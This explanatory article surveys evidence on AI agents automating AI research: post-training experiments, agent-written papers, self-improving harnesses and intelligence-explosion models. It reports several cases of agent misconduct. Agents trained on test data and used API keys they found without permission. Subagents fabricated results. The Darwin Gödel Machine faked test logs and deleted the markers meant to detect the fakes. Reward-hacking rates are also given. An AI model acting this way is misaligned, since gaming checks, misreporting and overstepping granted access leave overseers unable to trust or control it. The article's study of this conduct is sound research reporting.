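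A run by Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much an agent's results depend on choosing sensible experiments. The agent had ten hours to improve Gemma's programming ability. It started by training on 203,178 examples, without first timing a small run as an engineer probably would have. After five hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38% done and needed another nine hours. It timed out, leaving the agent less than four hours. The agent then trained on 20,000 examples, which raised the score from zero to 28.7%, and one more round brought it to 37.3%.

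Rank and colleagues found that some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already post-trained, or generating data without permission with API keys they had come across. A language model checks for forbidden training data and substituted models, and any run it catches gets only the base model's score.

Other researchers have since raised scores by organising the work for the agent. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), one system gives the agent explicit steps for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, and another keeps a tree of the data choices it has tried. But Wen and colleagues found that a fixed workflow made their agents worse. Such a workflow may suit post-training because the stages are well known, while an open problem can require a quick test of the premise before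 planning.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had to write a paper answering each question, and at least one of the original authors reviewed it. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

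One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU credits.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the table paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

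The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and treated a failed test as a refutation. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The table agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it began arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper,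 called this "a huge leap".

Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. A reviewing agent in their own harness never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, and it noticed many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although each had spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. Kirgis and colleagues think this shows that models judge research better than they produce it, but they point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

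To test whether the harness had caused these problems, the researchers repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. But Sol also ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left to test the best one properly.

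The results from these two papers may not generalise. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days, while the original authors had months, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting. The fault in the harness also wiped the table agent's working memory 14 times. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, they published the reviews for others to check, and the scores were low enough that a more sympathetic reviewer would probably still have rejected both papers.

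They found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make the papers more convincing. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. By contrast, agents did cheat in the two projects that gave them a score to raise. With so few runs the difference may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if agents cheat more when there is an automatic score to exploit.

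### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some researchers experiment on the agent itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI that improves itself. Chen, Wang and Qu complain that the field uses the same words for very different ambitions, and they sort the work by what the system improves and how much people remain involved. The three projects below improve the harness and leave the language model inside it unchanged.

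| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the system could rewrite | a coding agent, with its tools and workflow | the agent that does the task and the agent that rewrites it | a research agent's search strategy, memory and prompts |
| What stayed fixed | the procedure that produces instructions for each change | the set of tasks and the outer loop | the agent that proposes changes, the rule for accepting them, the tasks and the budgets |
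| How researchers checked the gains | other language models and programming languages | separate test problems and a new subject | hidden scores and four outside benchmarks |
| Whether it became better at improving | yes, on coding | yes in one transfer test, unclear over repeated rounds | inconclusive |

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own code. The system takes its name from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so Sakana's system instead tests each new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive from which later versions can branch. Keeping weaker versions mattered, because the best agent descended from several that had done worse than their parents.

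The system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. A version that couldn't improve itself did far worse. This suggests that the agents got better at improving themselves, as one might expect, since they are made of code and the task is to write code. The system also wrote logs of tests it had never run and later treated them as real. When the researchers rewarded it for fixing this, some versions deleted the markers they used to detect the fake logs.

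Getting better at a task doesn't help an agent rewrite itself if the task has nothing to do with programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that rewrites it in one program, and lets the second agent rewrite itself too. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from zero to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established system. A score of zero on a yes-or-no question suggests that the initial agent wasn't giving usable answers, so some of the gain probably came from basic repairs.

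The researchers also gave hyperagents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds of changes, the best grader these hyperagents produced had gained 0.630, while hyperagents without the earlier experience and agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing. This is the clearest sign in any of the three projects that a system learned something general about how to improve, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers repeated the process over several rounds.

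### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE² comes closest to the subject of machine-learning research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, work at Weco AI, a company that sells a research agent. AIDE², which Weco first reported in July, has an inner and an outer loop:

1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and proposes a change to the best one.
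2. The changed agent works on a set of research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's harness, within a fixed budget in dollars.
3. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits the solution it prefers.
4. The system grades that solution on hidden data. If the average grade beats the previous best, the changed agent becomes the new starting point.

A fixed budget prevents an agent from winning by spending more, and hidden grades make it harder to win by exploiting the public score. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 changes, and seven of them set a new best grade, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The commercial agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

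Some of this rise could be luck, because picking the highest of a hundred noisy grades tends to favor agents that happened to do well. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the commercial agent. One benchmark involved improving the core of a weather-forecasting program, which was unlike any of the tasks in the run.

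The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt and put its whole history in every prompt. The final version switches between five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a new strategy on its best solution so far. It also summarises its history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for experiments. One added rule, meant to avoid lucky results, never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues admit they can't tell which parts of the agent matter, which would be a problem for anyone maintaining it.

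On kernel tasks, which the run hadn't included, reward hacking fell from 55% of cases to 32%, compared with 39% for the commercial agent. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between the two agents is about three cases.

During the eight days, Weco's commercial agent proposed all the changes to the agent being improved. To find out whether the improved agent could do this job itself, Srikanth and colleagues put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent, in three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, a gain in speed that would be valuable if it held up. The researchers consider three runs too few to tell whether it would, and more would have cost too much.

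*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured the same skill from outside, by giving five models simple harnesses to improve and scoring the results on hidden tests. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, so raising a harness from 40% to 70% counts as 0.5. Claude Opus 5 averaged a gain of 0.63 on questions about office documents but only 0.29 on command-line tasks, where GPT-5.6 Terra gained almost nothing. The starting harnesses were deliberately crude, so these gains are weak evidence of how well the models would improve a good one.

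In the same tests, changing the model made more difference on average than changing its harness. If that is true in general, a loop that rewrites only the harness may soon have little left to gain until someone trains a better model.

### From the harness to the model

The stronger kind of loop would also change the language model. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna, saving the company's researchers several weeks, but Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The Decoder reports that the Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve its own training process over more than a hundred rounds.

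RSI-Dojo, from November, aims to make models better at this work. It generates many post-training tasks and records agents doing them, so that further training can build the skill into the model instead of the harness. A model that learned the skill well could, in principle, post-train its own successor. It would still need a goal, which in the existing experiments comes from benchmarks that people wrote.

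A researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. If the AI can't tell whether its work is any good, he said, the loop may stop after its first round. One response is to improve the evaluator as well. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a new AI evaluator can replace the old one at set points if it does better on examples with trusted answers, which people still have to supply. A panel of AI judges accepted papers by writing agents trained this way up to 1.86 times as often, but the judges may share some of the evaluators' weaknesses.

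### How much research depends on judgement

Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to, because researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished experts with a move in the game of Go. Clark sees no comparably impressive insight from AI in the ten years since, and he counts this as evidence against its creativity.

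Anthropic makes the same argument in an article that Clark co-wrote. Anthropic says that even if Claude never learns to choose good directions, researchers can each direct far more work by leaving everything else to Claude. The company also thinks research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

Wen and colleagues question whether taste matters much. They suggest that trying many directions may work as well as choosing wisely, if we judge a direction only by its results. Trying many was practical in their project because training a model took less than two hours. Suppose that one idea in twenty works. Finding a good one by trial and error then takes about 40 GPU-hours if each test needs two, but two million if each test needs 100,000. In the second case, a researcher whose ideas work twice as often saves about a million GPU-hours. Good judgement therefore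 matters more when experiments need more compute, and most for the largest training runs.

Laboratories reduce the cost by testing ideas on small models first. Somebody then has to judge which results will hold on large models, and a good result on a small model can be misleading, as it was for the method that failed on Sonnet 4.

Results from the NanoGPT speed-run, a contest to train a small model quickly, are mixed. In one test, summarised on the link-collecting site Backlist, coding agents mostly adjusted settings and recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made over months. In another experiment, listed by Kirgis and colleagues, the company Prime Intellect reports that agents beat the human baseline through a large automated search. Many small adjustments may suffice if somebody pays for enough attempts.

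Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could greatly speed up research without being able to do open-ended projects. But their agents' mistakes would also harm the incremental research that Clark describes. The agents had reasonable ideas but wasted them by trusting experiments that were too small, ignoring the most serious criticism and leaving half their money unspent. Somebody who scales up a model and sees what breaks must also judge every day whether a failed run means that the idea is wrong or only that the test was flawed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, which should show whether this judgement is improving as quickly as the coding.

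## How better code turns into faster AI progress

Better code can speed up AI progress in two ways. Faster training and serving software gets more work out of the same chips, and researchers who spend less time programming can finish more projects. Both gains have limits, because code can't run faster than the chip allows, and researchers who do no programming still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much agents can loosen these limits as they improve.

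### More work from the same chips

A faster kernel saves time only in its own part of the training run. Suppose a kernel takes up 40% of the run and an agent makes it 1.3 times as fast. Its part shrinks from 40% to 31% of the original time while the other 60% stays the same, so training becomes about 10% faster. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would be only 1.7 times as fast.

The speedup from improving all of the code at once is also limited. Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses. At 40% utilisation, perfect code would finish the same arithmetic 2.5 times as fast. Real code falls short of that because chips also spend time moving data.

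The 40% figure is only an example. Cunningham and colleagues use 50% in theirs, which leaves room for at most a twofold improvement. Outsiders can't calculate a current frontier model's utilisation without knowing how much computing its training took, and such data have been scarce since 2024.

These gains look modest compared with the growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, making training 10% faster is equivalent to about one month of that growth, and the full 2.5-fold speedup is equivalent to about nine months. A laboratory can get most of this gain only once for each kind of chip and model, though agents may let it do so sooner.

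The benefit also depends on which runs get faster. Epoch AI also estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If the 10% speed-up applied only to final runs, it would free less than 1% of that compute. The same speed-up in a framework that researchers use for every experiment would free about 9%.

Laboratories can get past the ceiling on utilisation by finding training methods that need less arithmetic. These improvements in algorithmic efficiency have no such obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Tuning kernels can't produce gains that large. Gains that large require new ideas and experiments to test them, so the larger question is how much agents speed up research.

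### Ten times faster at half the work

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on what faster programming can do. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In a ten-week research project, programming might take five weeks. If agents make the programming ten times as fast, those five weeks shrink to half a week and the project takes 5.5 weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would leave five weeks of other work, so faster programming alone can't more than double the project's speed.

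| Share of the work that agents speed up | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |

If agents already do half of a laboratory's work ten times as fast as people, making them a hundred times as fast at that half speeds up the laboratory only a little more. Having them do 80% of the work at ten times human speed roughly doubles the overall speed-up. The agents' weakness at choosing and interpreting experiments therefore holds back progress more than any remaining slowness at writing code.

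Amdahl's law assumes that people keep dividing their work in the same proportions, but a researcher who can get code written with almost no effort might test three ideas instead of spending a week deciding which is best. This helps only if there are enough chips to run all three tests.

### Can more thinking replace chips?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research computing K and research labour L have equal weight, research output is

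R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L). Labour here includes AI agents as well as people. The table shows how much output rises when labour grows and computing stays fixed:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | none |
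| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | none |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5, the formula gives the same 1.8 as Amdahl's law because the two calculations are identical. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually stops progress, however many agents a laboratory runs. If it is 1 or above, extra labour always helps, but less than proportionally.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying much more computing per researcher, computing must be fairly easy to substitute for researchers' labour. For example, if labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing and companies respond by using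 four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations. At that value, with equal weights, ten times the labour would produce 4.6 times the output, and output would have no upper limit as labour grew.

A second version of the estimate counts full-size experiments instead of raw computing, because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. If a laboratory has ten times as much computing for research but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. In this version, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

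We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their headcounts include sales and office staff, and some of the pay figures come from job postings.

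Whitfill and Wu consider a software-only intelligence explosion possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They find that fairly implausible, because the same condition would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion without help from AI.

A laboratory could measure σ much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing each team gets, then comparing the teams' progress, possibly with AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

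### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Computing may also limit how useful new ideas are once they are found. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold.

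They found most of the missing progress in methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The largest gain came from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023 gives a gap of several hundredfold.

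A second change was in how to divide computing between a larger model and more training data. An early rule favoured larger models, while DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" rule increased model size and training data in equal proportion. The choice makes little difference in small runs but more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain at 2023 scale, and these two changes made up 88% of it, measured logarithmically. At the scale of their small experiments, total progress since 2012 may have been only about 20-fold.

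If this is right, much of what people count as algorithmic progress came from buying more chips. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows each time a laboratory trains a larger model, even if nobody invents anything new. Progress could therefore slow considerably if the supply of chips stopped growing. Good ideas would also be harder to recognise, because a method that only helps at large scale may look useless in the small tests that agents are best at.

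The several-hundredfold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything else since 2023. Because the researchers counted arithmetic operations, their figures exclude improvements that save time without reducing the arithmetic, such as FlashAttention and other faster kernels, which can help at any scale.

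Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because that is what their employers paid for. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or agents would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how far research can go without new hardware.

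### If AI did all of the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out what would happen with full automation and fixed hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their answer depends mainly on the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The condition for acceleration takes three steps:

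1. If doubling all past effort yields r doublings of efficiency, then one more doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last.
2. When AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so the work gets done twice as fast.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

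Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 10 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | 2.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 2.4 months | 1 week |

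Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. Even with r at 0.7, this would take less than a year, so a process that is slowing down can still change a great deal. With r at 1.2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in about nine months. Research can't make a fixed set of chips infinitely useful, so r must fall at some point.

The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, and assumes that a huge increase in research labour would cut this to one or two months. The chips used to train a frontier model can then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do all of the research may be very inefficient. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

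### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to act from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
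| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but adjust the figure upwards. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the benefit of better training methods, which might double r. Improvements that let AI do new things, rather than the same things more cheaply, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4.

The historical estimates come from years in which researchers had more computing power every year, which accounts for some of the progress. Adjusting for fixed hardware lowers Forethought's best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 0.71 times as long. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether progress would accelerate or slow down. The upward and downward adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and each is large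 enough to change the answer.

### Objections from fixed hardware

Forethought's main reply to the shortage of computing power is that better software lets each experiment use less of it. If somebody finds a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run GPT-3-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version leads to the opposite conclusion. More efficient methods also let a laboratory train a better frontier model on the same chips, and if researchers must always test ideas near that moving frontier, the number of experiments they can run doesn't rise.

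The disagreement therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Later that year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important changes of the past decade showed much of their value only at scale, which weakens the case for relying on small experiments.

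Training time is another obstacle. If a new generation of models takes two months to train, software can't keep improving itself every two weeks by training new generations. Forethought replies that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

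*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models both this delay and the loss of some gains along the way. After evaluation, training and deployment, only part of an improvement may remain to make the next round more productive. An agent might double the speed of one stage of development while the other stages still delay the release.

Nobody knows how far an explosion could go before r fell below 1. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the limit by asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In an online discussion, its author called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic outcomes, would be fair.

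### A threshold of 15% per point

Full automation hasn't happened yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if laboratories added no people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency > 1

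The return to research, which plays the same role as r, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Capability is measured with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A model's score is estimated to rise by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The middle quantity must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At exactly this threshold, doubling efficiency yields a model that is 4.5 points better. That improvement doubles research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

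The best available evidence suggests the actual figure is around 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. If AI did not speed up researchers at all in February 2025 but made them four times as fast by 2026, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity would have risen by 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about half instead of doubling it, so with no other inputs each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

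Even 9% is likely too high. Staff probably overestimated their gains, and faster people don't speed up research as a whole by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is also a third, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

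Other assumptions have the opposite effect. One estimate they list is that efficiency has recently grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The possible errors are larger than the gap between 9% and 15%, so the calculation is weak evidence that laboratories are below the threshold.

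The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the current figure may be higher. If researchers went from twice to four times their original speed over the last four of the 16 points, the gain over that stretch would be 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold if it applied to all research effort. To find the current figure, a laboratory would have to measure how much each new model speeds up work compared with the previous model, not just compared with using no AI.

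Better models also bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips for training, experiments and agents. Together with the software loop, this feedback can help produce an acceleration that neither would sustain alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, and local opposition to data centres could hold it back. They cite a report that opponents stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

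### While people still do part of the work

Forethought's formula relies on AI doing all the research, so doubling the number of agents doubles the research done. If some tasks still need people, doubling the agents less than doubles the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two benefits that better technology has in that case. Agents get more done with the same chips on the tasks they already handle, and they take over tasks that used to require people. In the paper's model, when technology improves by 1%, the agents' output per unit of computing rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%.

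The value of μ is decisive when people's time limits research. In the simplest case, every result requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, and agents finish theirs almost instantly. If μ is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the share of tasks left to people, so the same people complete twice as much research, as if the whole workforce had doubled. For other values of μ, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − μ) times as long as the last.

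With r at 1.2, that factor is 0.89 if μ is 1, but 1.26 if μ is 0.5. Research can therefore accelerate well before AI can do all of it, if agents take over new kinds of work quickly enough. It can also slow down while agents keep getting better at the tasks they already do. Learning to tell a failed idea from a badly designed experiment would affect μ much more than writing kernels faster does.

Another way to judge how far automation has gone is to look at the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI agents. If the laboratory spends sensibly, that share should reflect how much its research depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite older data implying that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more agents. For a point to raise total research effort by 15%, agents would then have to account for between half and all of the research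 budget. No laboratory has published how much of its budget goes to agents.

Running more agents hasn't worked well so far on at least one research problem. Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR compared what people and agents achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speed-run. People's progress costs roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so other models or harnesses might do better. But if agents quickly use up the easy improvements, the extra copies in Forethought's model would be worth much less than extra researchers.

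Uneven automation could also make progress come in bursts, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until agents learn to improve the other process or people do it themselves. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts in work where checking a change takes few resources, such as making inference faster, and smaller boosts where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures.

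A spurt like this could raise scores on programming and optimisation without making AI much better at other work. But it could also lead to wider gains, because an agent trying only to improve a benchmark might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. That would help with the tasks that had been holding research back.

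## Whether progress has accelerated, and what forecasters expect

If AI is speeding up its own development, models should be improving faster than before, even after allowing for extra chips and staff. A self-sustaining loop would also keep the rate of improvement rising. Public data show a fairly steady rate since 2024. Unpublished data from Anthropic show its models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Anthropic data are the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but most of the details are secret.

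### A steady line on the public chart

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate is almost the same in its data up to September 2026, which show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year.

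Coding agents can't have caused the change in 2024, because Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code in early 2025. A more likely cause is the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend line stayed nearly straight as agents became widespread.

If progress is getting harder, the trend can stay a straight line even while AI contributes a lot. Suppose each year's 15 points take three times as much research effort as the previous year's, while hiring and new chips only double the effort available. AI then has to supply another factor of 1.5 every year to keep progress steady. After three years it would be multiplying the laboratory's research effort by 3.4, and the line on the chart would still be straight. Steady growth does suggest that AI's help has not outpaced the rising difficulty, at least in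 the models that companies have released.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it was to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: agents could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability added less speed than the last, and further acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think it has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

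In November, Naam added newer evidence from OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on benchmarks. But it covers only four months at one company, and researchers may give agents messier tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the figure down.

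### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's November assessment, by contrast, suggests that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. According to the main result, quoted by thezvi, its models' scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that progress is "around twice" as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

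Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

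The case for acceleration also depends a good deal on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without them, thezvi concedes, one could read the chart as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the usual rate of progress before and after it. Outsiders who look only at public models may therefore be months behind, but they also can't check the unreleased ones.

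According to Infobae, METR gives two reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

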